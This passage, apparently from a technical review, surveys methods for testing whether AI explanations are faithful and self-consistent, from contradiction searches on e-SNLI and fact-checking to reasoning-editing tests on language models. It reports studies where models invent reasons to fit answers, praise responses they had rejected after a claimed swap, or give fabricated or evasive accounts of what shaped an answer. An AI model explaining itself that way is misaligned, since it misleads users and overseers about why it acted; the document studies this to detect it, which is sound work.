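| CoS-E | CAGE | 61.4% | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |

On e-SNLI, the search succeeded four times as often on the joint model as on NILE, although their label accuracy is almost identical. This difference should not be attributed to joint training, because NILE had a slightly higher hit rate, meaning it was slightly more likely to generate each statement the search wrote.

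The two rates can disagree because the search made many more attempts on WT5-base than on NILE. Jang and colleagues don't report how many statements the search wrote for NILE, but the two rates imply around 16,000, compared with 88,000 for WT5-base, if successful items had about as many hits each for both models. The rules apply only to certain kinds of sentence, and NILE's explanations seem to fit them less often. The success rate therefore depends on a model's writing style as well as its consistency.

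The reverse explainer started from the same pretrained T5 model as WT5-base, so it may also be better at finding hypotheses that lead WT5-base to generate contradictory explanations. NILE uses different pretrained models and an entirely different design. To isolate the effect of joint training, the search would have to be run on both WT5-base and a pair of T5 models of the same size, a classifier and a generator, trained separately on the same data.

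For CoS-E, the question and the correct answer are the context, and only the two wrong options vary. The test set has 950 questions, so the success rates correspond to only nine questions for WT5-base and four for CAGE. Even if the two systems were equally consistent, 13 successes would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time.

Some of CAGE's contradictions are also doubtful. For a question about what a stove does to the place it is in, CAGE generated "a stove heats the room" with one set of answer options and "a stove heats the outside" with another. These explanations are strange together, but they could both be true. WT5-base produced a clearer contradiction. Its explanation was that a person who is good at sports "is considered talented", but when the options included "untalented", its explanation was that such a person "is considered untalented".

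Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations don't necessarily mean fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, WT5-base got higher human ratings than CAGE but contradicted itself on nine questions, compared with CAGE's four. On e-SNLI, the search succeeded less often against the model with the better ratings. The difference on CoS-E is weak evidence for the conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible because the raters saw one explanation at a time, and a single bad one such as "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" barely lowers an average over 200 explanations.

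### What a contradiction proves

If two explanations contradict each other, at least one is unfaithful or the model based at least one of its decisions on a mistake. If both explanations were faithful and the model had based both decisions on correct information about the context, both explanations would be true, which is impossible.

The example of the dog and the husky, from Camburu and colleagues, shows why it is hard to tell which. Suppose that the picture shows a beagle, and that the model handled the question about the animal properly. At least three different processes could have led it to say that there is no husky, because there is no dog:

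| What the model did when asked about a husky | Is "there is no dog" faithful? | Is the decision sound? |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to detect the beagle | Yes | No |
| It detected the beagle and recognised that it isn't a husky | No | Yes |
| It said no because that was the usual answer to such questions in training | No | No |

The output is the same in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them by reading it. Asking the model directly whether there is a dog doesn't distinguish them either, because the model may detect the dog when the question mentions one but miss it when the question is about a husky.

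A search for contradictory explanations is most useful in cases like the beagle, where both answers are correct and an accuracy score would not reveal a problem. It is less necessary for the snowboarder, because the labels already conflict. The model predicted that the premise entails "A guy is outside in the snow" but contradicts "The guy is outside". The first sentence implies the second, so at least one label must be wrong, and a simple consistency test on the labels would have found the problem.

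In the pair about the prisoner, by contrast, only the explanations conflict, over whether the man is a prisoner. The model predicted neutral for the hypothesis that mentions the prison cafeteria and entailment for the one that doesn't. These labels are compatible, since a premise can entail that a prisoner is talking to guards without saying where. Someone who runs such a search should therefore sort the results by whether the labels conflict, because simpler tests would miss the pairs with compatible labels.

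In the snowboarder example, we know that a decision was faulty, but not whether the explanation was faithful. The label network received only the explanation as input, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label. But the generator may have favoured contradiction for some other reason and then generated the usual wording for that label. Kumar and Talukdar raised this objection against the design in general.

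Finding no contradictions proves even less about whether the explanations are faithful. A model that predicts the label "contradiction" from the word "sleeping" alone could give the same kind of explanation every time without mentioning that word, so its explanations would be consistent but unfaithful.

Large language models complicate this search because their outputs usually involve random sampling. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. When the explanations for two different inputs contradict each other, the difference between the inputs may therefore not be the cause. Running the original input several times provides a baseline. If the contradictory explanation appears in those runs, the model is unreliable, but the change of input didn't cause the contradiction.

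### Searches on large language models

The largest recent search builds the conflict into the questions, so it doesn't need a reverse explainer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. The models reason in writing before they answer, so their reasoning corresponds to the explanation in an explanation-first model.

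In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no, explaining that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

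To separate such cases from random variation, Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of the same type had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. The correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that leaning.

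Across 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the share of pairs that met all three conditions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Here too, accuracy did not reliably predict consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was about as accurate as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its rate was 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for the older model. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger thinking budget slightly raised its rate. It invented reasons for a yes or a no in some cases where, with the smaller budget, it had declined to answer for lack of information.

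The study also offers some evidence on the question Camburu and colleagues left open. In the median model, 52% of the contradictory pairs differed only in the facts cited, for example with two release dates for the same film. The model may have recalled different dates when the wording changed, in which case its stated reasoning would be faithful and the contradiction would come from faulty recall. In another 18% of pairs, the model cited the same facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with its idea of "south". Different recall can't explain these pairs, and their explanations look much more like reasons made up to fit an answer.

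Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that many of the factual differences are also altered to fit the answer, because the model tends to cite the correct value for one question and a wrong value for the reverse. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they selected pairs in which the model mostly gets one question right and the other wrong, and ordinary recall errors would also produce a wrong fact on one side of such pairs. A better argument is that the errors follow the model's general bias towards yes or no, which its reasoning never mentions. The researchers also found that this bias is partly detectable in the model's internal activations before the reasoning begins, but they say they haven't established causation.

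The figures on ambiguity may be the most useful ones for anyone building a similar search. In earlier versions of the dataset, rates of apparent contradiction ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. They fell to the published range after five rounds of checking for questions that a reasonable person could answer the same way in both directions. Many of the apparent contradictions therefore came from ambiguous questions rather than from the models.

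Because this search depends on the answers, it misses pairs like the one about the prisoner. If a model gives two different release dates for a film but answers both questions correctly, the pair counts as consistent. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the explanation instead. It breaks the explanation into simple statements and turns these into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer that the explanation implies. The best version produced a fully suitable question 45% of the time, compared with 38.3% for a language model alone. The test covered only 20 explanations, and it measured the quality of the questions, not how often the model contradicted itself.

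An example from Villa and colleagues shows why a test of label-explanation agreement should come before a search for contradictions. The input is a question about which of two dinner guests is giving, the one donating items for an auction or the one handing out flyers. The model answers that it is the guest with the flyers, but its explanation says that the guest with the auction items is giving. From this output, the system wrote two questions, one with the expected reply that donating is giving and the other with the expected reply that it isn't. Any consistent pair of replies would then register as a contradiction. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a mismatch between an explanation and the answer it accompanies.

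Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, looked for contradictory explanations from models that answer questions about pictures. One method replaced words in the question with synonyms. For example, a model explained that a skier's goggles were for eye protection when the question had "wearing", but that she was taking a photograph when it had "using" instead. However, they measured the overall effect by how much the explanations overlap with human ones, which doesn't count contradictions. This measure is even less suitable for their other method, which removes from the picture an object that the explanation mentions but the question and answer don't. A model that correctly stops mentioning the object would lose overlap and seem less consistent.

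A search can also compare an explanation with the model's answers to other questions, rather than with a second explanation. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly" but answers no when asked whether penguins can. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. If a model says it refuses requests involving discrimination, the statement counts as consistent only if it predicts how the model responds to such requests.

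Such general statements are common in e-SNLI, where most explanations rely on everyday knowledge. "Snowboarding is done outside" doesn't mention the guy in the red jacket, so it should hold for every premise about snowboarding. Camburu and colleagues note that in such cases their search could vary the premise as well as the hypothesis, which would give it many more chances to find a contradiction, but they left this for future work.

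## Running the contradiction search on a fact-checking system

In claim verification, the evidence can serve as the search's fixed context and the claim as the part that varies. E-BART reads both as a single text with a separator between them, so its reverse explainer would take the evidence and an explanation and generate a claim. It could learn this from the e-FEVER examples that Brand and colleagues used to train E-BART.

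No published study seems to run the full search on a fact-checking system. The nearest studies mostly change the claim and compare the verdicts. This is a different test, because two explanations can contradict each other even when their verdicts are compatible.

### Five claims about Janet Leigh

E-BART refuted the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, explaining that she wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, including two novels. The evidence also describes her as an American actress, singer, dancer and author. The table is a constructed example that adds four claims about the same evidence, and E-BART produced none of the explanations in it. The second column lists the verdicts that are logically possible for each new claim if "Refutes" is correct for the original.

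| New claim | Possible verdicts | Explanation compatible with E-BART's | Explanation that contradicts E-BART's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: Janet Leigh was capable of writing. | Supports | "Janet Leigh was an author." | "Janet Leigh was an author but never wrote a novel." |
| Paraphrase: Janet Leigh could not write. | Refutes | "Janet Leigh wrote two novels." | "Janet Leigh wrote only one book." |
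| More specific: Janet Leigh was an actress who was incapable of writing. | Refutes | "Janet Leigh was an actress and an author." | "Janet Leigh was an actress who wrote her first book in 2003." |
| More general: There were kinds of book that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing. | Any of the three | "The evidence does not say what kinds of book she was unable to write." | "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing novels." |

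Every explanation in the last column fits a verdict that its row allows. For example, an author who never wrote a novel was still capable of writing. A test that compares only the verdicts would therefore pass all four pairs.

Verdict tests are also stricter for some variants than for others. With three possible verdicts for each claim, a pair of claims has nine possible combinations of verdicts. Three of these are logically consistent if the variant is a negation or paraphrase of the original claim, but six are if it is more specific or more general.

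The variants are easy to get wrong. "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing novels" is more general than the original claim, because anyone who can't write at all can't write novels, even though the added word makes it look more specific. The third row avoids this problem by adding a separate fact. Its verdict follows the verification prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which treats a compound claim as refuted if any part is refuted.

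Negations of compound claims are even harder. "Janet Leigh was an actress who was capable of writing" is not the negation of the claim in the third row, because both would be false if she had never been an actress. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), people and a language model checked a set of negated test items. Both approved the grammar in 230 of 240 decisions, but the scope of the negation in only 185. People should therefore check the variants before anyone counts contradictions.

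People also draw inferences that strict logic does not support. Most readers of "four books, including two novels" infer that the other two books were not novels. An explanation that Leigh wrote three novels would strike them as a contradiction, although both statements could be true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that systems based on formal logic miss misleading claims because of such differences. A tester could count these cases separately from strict contradictions.

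### Writing statements that contradict a factual explanation

The existing rules for writing contradictions hardly apply to E-BART's explanation. The explanation contains no "not" and fits none of the templates of Camburu and colleagues, so their search would discard it. Of the three rules in the faster search by Jang and colleagues, only the noun rule applies. It might turn "including two novels" into "including two poems", which is strange but doesn't clearly contradict the original.

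Explanations in fact-checking mostly consist of names, numbers and dates, so the search needs rules that change those. The new statement also has to contradict the original. "Wrote three books" doesn't contradict "wrote four books", because someone who wrote four also wrote three, so the search should use "wrote only three books". A large language model could write such statements more flexibly, if someone checks a sample.

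The last step couldn't rely on exact matching either, because a fact-checker can contradict itself in many different words. Camburu and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise contradictory pairs of explanations, but left this for future work.

### When the system retrieves new evidence for each claim

Many fact-checking systems search for evidence separately for each claim, so the context is no longer fixed. The search might return the passage about Leigh's books for the original claim and a passage about her films for the claim that she is an actress. If the second explanation is that the evidence mentions no writing, both explanations may accurately describe what the model read.

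A tester should therefore run the search twice. In the first run, the tester freezes the evidence, so that every claim in a group comes with the same passages. The simplest way is to merge the passages retrieved for all the claims in the group. The tester then has to rerun the original claim too, because its evidence has changed. The second run is end to end, with new retrieval for each claim, and shows how often users would see contradictions. If a contradiction appears only in the end-to-end run, retrieval is the likely cause, and the tester can confirm this by giving the model each set of passages in turn.

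Wording alone can affect both retrieval and the verdict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that the main problem with a set of climate claims from social media was their slang and hashtags, which had few words in common with the scientific articles. Models then predicted "not enough information" for claims that the articles supported in different words.

Freezing the evidence doesn't prevent such verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged the same claims from identical evidence. No model abstained on 76 of 215 claims, and at least seven abstained on 26. A search that starts from claims like those 26 would probably produce many noncommittal explanations, which are hard to contradict.

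### "Not enough information" and graded verdicts

Suppose the explanation for the paraphrase about Leigh were "The evidence does not say whether Janet Leigh wrote anything." This wouldn't contradict the statement that she wrote four books, since a fact can be true without appearing in the evidence. With frozen evidence, however, the tester can compare what the two explanations imply about the evidence, and one relies on a sentence about her books that the other implies is missing. The search should record this as a contradiction only in the frozen run.

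Ignoring changes to or from abstention would leave out much of the instability. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) changed the labels that mark sources as more or less trustworthy while keeping the claims the same. Of the 29 claims whose verdict changed in at least four of five training runs, 24 changed mainly through abstention and five through a reversal. When *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed evidence step by step, the highest rate of direct switches between "supports" and "refutes" was 2.98%. Moving to "not enough information" is the right response in that test, but it would be a fault in a test that uses paraphrases and keeps the evidence fixed.

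Contradictions are harder to identify when verdicts use a scale of five or six grades. PolitiFact's "half true" rating, for example, can be right for both a claim and its negation. If a claim gets "true" and its paraphrase gets "mostly true", the difference is hardly large enough to be a contradiction. A tester could compare it with the differences between repeated runs of the same claim. The explanations are more useful here, because "she wrote four books" and "she wrote only one book" conflict whatever the ratings.

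### Comparing long explanations

When two explanations each have several sentences, an entailment model can compare every sentence of one with every sentence of the other. Small error rates add up over these comparisons, as they do with local coherence. Two five-sentence explanations make 25 pairs, so if the model wrongly flags 2% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

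*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how unreliable entailment models can be. The study compared them with three large language models on scientific claims. When the two kinds of model disagreed, the language model was right 76% to 78% of the time and the entailment model was right 12% to 14% of the time. In most disagreements, the entailment model predicted support or contradiction while the language model predicted "not enough evidence".

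A language model could therefore remove many false alarms, but it might also dismiss real contradictions. In the same study, Qwen3 labeled 289 of 858 supported claims "not enough evidence". These figures come from comparing claims with evidence, so the error rates may differ for pairs of explanations. People should read the pairs that both models flag and a sample of those that only one flags.

They should also read some pairs that neither model flags, because a contradiction can depend on more than one sentence. For example, "She published a novel in 1984. She never published anything else" contradicts "She wrote four published books", but neither of its two sentences does alone.

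### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no contradictions doesn't put an upper limit on how many exist. The reverse explainer may have proposed the wrong claims, or the comparison may have missed contradictions that did appear. A tester can measure how often the comparison misses contradictions by adding explanations with known contradictions and counting how many it detects, but this doesn't measure how often the reverse explainer proposes the wrong claims.

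Putting an upper limit on the contradiction rate requires a random sample from a defined population. If people read 300 random pairs of explanations for claims that share evidence and find no contradictions, the rate in that population is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit doesn't apply to claims designed to cause contradictions.

Most random pairs are about different details, so it helps to sample by similarity. *CaseFacts* (2026) looked for contradictions among claims about legal cases by drawing 1,000 pairs from each of seven similarity bands. Most of the contradictions were among the more similar pairs. To estimate an overall rate from such a sample, a tester has to weight each band's rate by the band's share of all pairs.

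Large language models also need a baseline of repeated runs. *Beyond Verdicts* generated each verdict and explanation three times. This gives only a rough baseline, because an explanation that appears in 10% of runs would be missing from all three about 73% of the time.

### Published tests of verdicts

The most direct tests use a statement and its opposite. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models answer consistently when given a fact and a false counterpart with the same context.

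The researchers made each counterpart by swapping an entity rather than adding "not". For The Millers, this would mean replacing CBS with NBC. A model that rejects both statements is wrong about CBS, but its answers don't contradict each other, because a third network could have aired the series. If the test counts such answers as inconsistent, it partly measures accuracy. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a clearer failure from the same research, in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

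*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tested language models that simulated public opinion, not fact-checking systems. It compared their estimates that a statement is true with their estimates that it is false. With evidence in the prompt, 215 of 288 pairs from Qwen and 210 of 288 from Llama were exactly consistent. For every model, with and without evidence, this comparison revealed larger inconsistencies than paraphrasing did, which is a reason to try negations first in a search. Explicit negation made the inconsistency larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma, so the search should include both "capable" and "not incapable".

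Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of paraphrases in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They tested 11 open-weight models on claims about tables and figures from scientific papers. Each claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with an altered version of that evidence that refutes it. Another language model rewrote the claims in five styles, such as better grammar or a more cautious tone, or inserted a single word. The researchers then ran every model ten times on each input.

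Accuracy changed little, and in most cases fewer than 15% of verdicts flipped. But a cautious tone raised the probability of "support" for refuted claims by 2.4 to 9 percentage points in all 11 models. This usually didn't change the verdict because the models gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs.

Some of these changes may be correct. "Approximately 46.6% of participants" is a more general claim than "46.6% of participants", so more evidence supports it. Wu and colleagues found that the shifts remained after they removed rewrites with hedges before numbers or comparisons, though they acknowledge that their filter can't catch every change in meaning. Annotators judged that only 81.8% of the rewrites they checked kept the original meaning, so changes in meaning could account for most of a flip rate below 15%. These results don't show whether the models' explanations contradicted each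 other.

### Published tests of explanations

There is less evidence about explanations. In the bachelor's thesis *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Serafeimidi (2025) left the claim and evidence unchanged but added a sentence such as "This claim is considered False" to the prompt. She tested GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with eight prompt styles on 350 PolitiFact claims about numbers, and also on 150 claims that require evidence from several sources.

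When the PolitiFact claims carried a wrong "False" label, GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the label 47% to 73% of the time for most prompt styles, and Llama's matched it 38% to 68%. Some of these verdicts would have been "False" even without the label, since the models often made mistakes. An automatic rater scored how well each explanation matched the evidence, from 1 to 5, and for most prompt styles the average score changed by no more than 0.1.

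The models could therefore justify different verdicts from the same evidence without visibly lowering this score. They may have emphasised different facts, which needn't be a contradiction, or the rater may have missed false statements. Serafeimidi didn't compare the explanations with each other. That comparison would be an easy first search, because it needs no reverse explainer and the evidence is already fixed.

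*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* compares explanations directly. Its example claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A knowledgeable model names Canberra whether it is prompted to assume that the claim is true or false, so its explanations are consistent. The paper's example of weaker consistency pairs "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital due to its prominence" with "Canberra is the capital, though Sydney is culturally significant". These statements are compatible, so an accurate entailment model should find no contradiction between them. The method also differs from the search because the prompt specifies what the model should assume.

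## Testing whether the label and the explanation depend on the same things inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests of whether a joint model uses the same information for its label and its explanation, which a search for contradictions can't show because it only compares finished outputs. Both tests damage the input and measure whether the label and the explanation get worse together. If they do, the two outputs show *association*. Association is necessary for faithfulness, because an explanation that reports what led to the label should be affected by whatever affects the label. It isn't sufficient, because the same damage can affect two unconnected processes.

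The tested models are versions of T5-base, fine-tuned on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E. They output the label first, as WT5 does.

### Adding noise to the input

T5 turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The first test, *robustness equivalence*, adds random noise to every embedding. The noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the tester raises its variance in steps. At each step the label and the explanation can each be stable or unstable, which gives four outcomes:

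| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | Fits association | Counts against it |
| **Label unstable** | Counts against it | Fits association |

Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked the labels by measuring accuracy and counting how many predictions changed. They tracked the explanations with their variant of simulatability, which scores guesses against the correct label.

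On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that both outputs are stable up to about 15 and unstable from 20, and draw similar conclusions for the other two datasets. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a valid explanation. At 20 it gave no recognisable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

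Part of this coincidence comes from the output format. The model has to write "explanation:" between the label and the explanation. When noise stops it from doing so, the researchers can't tell where the label ends and count it as wrong. This is why accuracy falls to zero under heavy noise instead of the one in three expected from guessing. Losing the format therefore lowers both scores at once. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options would avoid this because it needs no separator.

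The published curves are also averages over a whole dataset. If noise breaks half of the labels and half of the explanations, the curves would look the same whether both outputs broke on the same questions or on entirely different ones. Anyone who repeats the test should check each question and count how often noise breaks only the label, only the explanation, both, or neither.

A model could still pass the test with explanations that don't support its labels. In one of the published examples, the label is "stress" and the explanation is "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which gives no reason for stress. Yet the example fits the pattern the test looks for, because the label stays the same and the explanation hardly changes up to a variance of 15, and both collapse at 20.

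### Removing the most important words

The second test, *feature importance agreement*, checks whether the words that matter for one output also matter for the other. It measures importance with gradients, which show how much a small change in an input token's embedding would change the score (the logit) that the model gives to a token of its output. If xᵢ is the embedding of input token i and lₖ is the logit of output token k, then:

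importance of token i = Σₖ ‖∂lₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁

The double bars mean that the absolute values of the gradient are added up. Summing over the tokens of the label gives the token's importance for the label, and summing over the tokens of the explanation gives its importance for the explanation. The test then has four steps:

1. Find the 10%, 20% or 30% of input tokens that matter most for the label.
2. Mask them in the training and test data.
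3. Train a new joint model on the masked data and measure the quality of its explanations.
4. Compare this with a model trained after masking the same share of tokens at random.

The random baseline is needed because removing nearly a third of any text hurts performance. The procedure is then reversed by masking the tokens that matter most for the explanation and measuring label accuracy.

On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens most important to the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens most important to the label. On all three datasets, masking the tokens most important to the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did.

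This is a low bar. Wiegreffe and colleagues count a result in either direction as agreement if it is "notably different from random", and a model whose two outputs shared only a few important words could probably pass. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise both tests for loosely defined thresholds and weakly justified design choices.

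In the jogging example, an unfaithful explanation could pass this test. If the model predicts contradiction from "sleeping" alone, the explanation still depends on the same word, because it has to mention that a man can't jog and sleep at the same time. Removing the word damages both outputs, even though the model didn't use the reason in the explanation to predict the label.

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude only that the joint models pass a "necessary sanity check", and say that neither property is sufficient for faithfulness.

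### How unconnected outputs could pass both tests

Imagine a model like the PolitiFact one, with two heads on a shared encoder but no learned connections between them.

Suppose noise makes the encoder's output unusable for 60 of 100 inputs. Both heads fail on those 60 and, if they are otherwise competent, succeed on the other 40. Every input then has one of the two outcomes that fit association, so the model passes the first test perfectly. It also passes the second, because masking a word hides it from both heads, and a sensible label and a sensible explanation need many of the same words. Yet replacing the label head with one that chose labels at random would not change the explanations.

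The tests could find an association even without a shared encoder, because a classifier and a generator trained separately on the same data would also struggle with the same noise and need many of the same words. Separately trained models would be the obvious control, but Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their tests only on joint models, so we don't know how much association separate models would have shown. If separate models showed as much, the tests would mostly be measuring how much input damage the task can tolerate.

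T5 differs from the imagined model because its explanation can depend on the label that precedes it. This makes the noise test harder to interpret, since the noise might garble only the label, and the explanation might then suffer because it follows a garbled label. A tester could check this by keeping the noise but giving the decoder the original label as the start of its output. If the explanation recovers, the noise was damaging it through the label.

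The tests can still rule some things out. If labels had remained stable at a variance of 30 while explanations broke down at 15, the label would have to depend on something the explanation did not need, perhaps a single cue word. If masking the words most important to the label had harmed the explanations no more than random masking, the explanations would probably have come from other parts of the input and could hardly be reports of what led to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues found neither pattern in their T5 models, at least on average.

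### Forcing a different label

Damaging the input affects both the label and the explanation, so it can't show whether one depends on the other. To find that out, a tester has to change one output and leave the input alone. The order of the outputs determines which change is informative.

| Design | Force a different label | Replace the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate heads | The explanation can't change | The label can't change |
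| Label first | If the explanation changes sides, it depends on the label. If not, it comes from the input. | The label can't change |
| Explanation first | The explanation can't change | If the label changes too, it depends on the explanation. If not, it comes from the input. |

In a label-first model, the tester writes a different label at the start of the output and lets the decoder continue. In the example of the man leaning over a pickup truck, the label for "A man is touching a truck" is entailment, so the tester starts the output with "contradiction" instead. If the model still generates the explanation that leaning over the truck implies touching it, the explanation comes from the input, and the original label and explanation agreed because both matched the input. If the new explanation supports contradiction, it depends on the label.

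It can be a bad sign when the explanation depends on the label. If a model justifies every forced label as convincingly as its own, agreement between label and explanation is no evidence that the label has a good basis. The best result for a reader is an explanation that supports the forced label only by making a plainly false claim, because the input then still limits what the model can justify. A judge model can measure how often the explanation switches to support the forced label, but people have to check whether the new explanations are true. A weak explanation may also only reflect unfamiliarity, since the model never saw a wrong label in training.

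The closest published experiment uses conversation instead of forcing the decoder. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose the better of two chatbot responses. In the next message, Wu calmly told them that they had chosen the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the swap in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it after the swap as "focused, clear, and relevant".

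Most of these models could easily detect the swap because their original reasons were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted significantly more swaps, though six still accepted almost none. This condition is closer to a label-first model, which has no earlier reasoning to check the label against. Forcing the label in the decoder is a stronger intervention still, because a model trained on a fixed format has no way to reject the label in its output.

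Models can also write useful explanations for labels that they didn't predict. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, gave it the correct label and had it explain that label. When used as examples in later prompts, these explanations helped more on average than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers. A useful explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model reached the label itself.

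A judge should read the whole explanation in these tests. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in how a model responds when told to reason towards a given wrong answer to a maths problem. The model first solves the problem correctly, then adds an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. In one case it derived 18, then arbitrarily changed the calculation to get 36. A judge who read only the last line would conclude that the explanation supports 36, although most of it supports 18, the correct answer.

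### Replacing the explanation

For an explanation-first model, the tester replaces the generated explanation with one that supports another label, then has the model recompute its label. E-BART's output about The Millers is an accidental version of this test, since the label matched the evidence rather than the explanation. One case proves little, but running the test on a few hundred claims would show whether E-BART's labels are usually unaffected by its explanations.

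If the replacement explanation states its conclusion outright, the model may copy the label from it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), GPT-5 makes small edits to each model's own reasoning, such as negations and word swaps, so that it implies the opposite answer without stating it. Editing each model's own reasoning keeps the text close to what that model would write.

The test also needs harmless edits for comparison, because a label that changes whenever the text does isn't responding specifically to the argument. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) takes the share of answers that flip under the strongest edits and subtracts the share that flip under the weakest, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the strongest edits flip 70% of labels and the weakest flip 20%, the score is 50 points. In the paper's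 tests of small models, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA generally scored well when the reasoning was edited but poorly when the input was, and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA showed the reverse.

The largest test of this kind is by Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. They ran 12 open reasoning models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, on 7,186 problems, 939 of which ask whether a scientific table supports a claim. The researchers placed flawed reasoning for a wrong answer at the start of each model's own reasoning and let the model continue. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

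- **Stance consistency.** With and without the flawed reasoning, the model supports the same answer from its reasoning through to its final answer, or explicitly justifies any change.
- **Causal influence.** The flawed reasoning changes which answer the model supports, either in its later reasoning or in its final answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the first condition. A reader could detect this kind of failure from the text, for example when the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without comment. After controlling for model and task, Han and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

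Under the second condition, a model that notices the flaw, points it out and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful. Its later reasoning still supports that answer, so the definition treats it the same as a model that ignored the inserted text. This may be one reason why failures were concentrated in maths and code, where a wrong step is easy to spot. Builders who use this test should count explicit corrections separately.

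Closed models are harder to test this way because their interfaces often block edits to the reasoning. Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, but the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

If the label changes to match a replacement explanation, then explanations can influence labels, but this doesn't show where the original explanation came from. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a model writing its reasoning first may still reach a conclusion early and then generate a justification for it.

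The result also applies only to text that comes before the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts into a model's reasoning a reason to leave something out of its answer, such as Einstein, and then asks the model why the answer omitted it. A reply counts as disclosure only if it attributes the omission to the inserted reason. It counts as fabricated if it gives a different, incorrect cause, and as evasive if it gives none. Many systems hide their reasoning and show users only a short explanation written afterwards, so a builder has to test that explanation separately.

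### Comparing what each output takes from the input

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the outputs alone and compares how much each input token contributed to them. It builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors:

1. For each token j of the input, estimate its Shapley value φⱼ. This is the average change in the model's output probability when token j is visible instead of hidden, over many combinations of the other tokens.
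2. Divide by the total size of all the contributions, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|, so that the label and the explanation are on the same scale.
3. If the output has several tokens, average rⱼ over them.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the label's list of contributions and the explanation's. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and higher means more similar.

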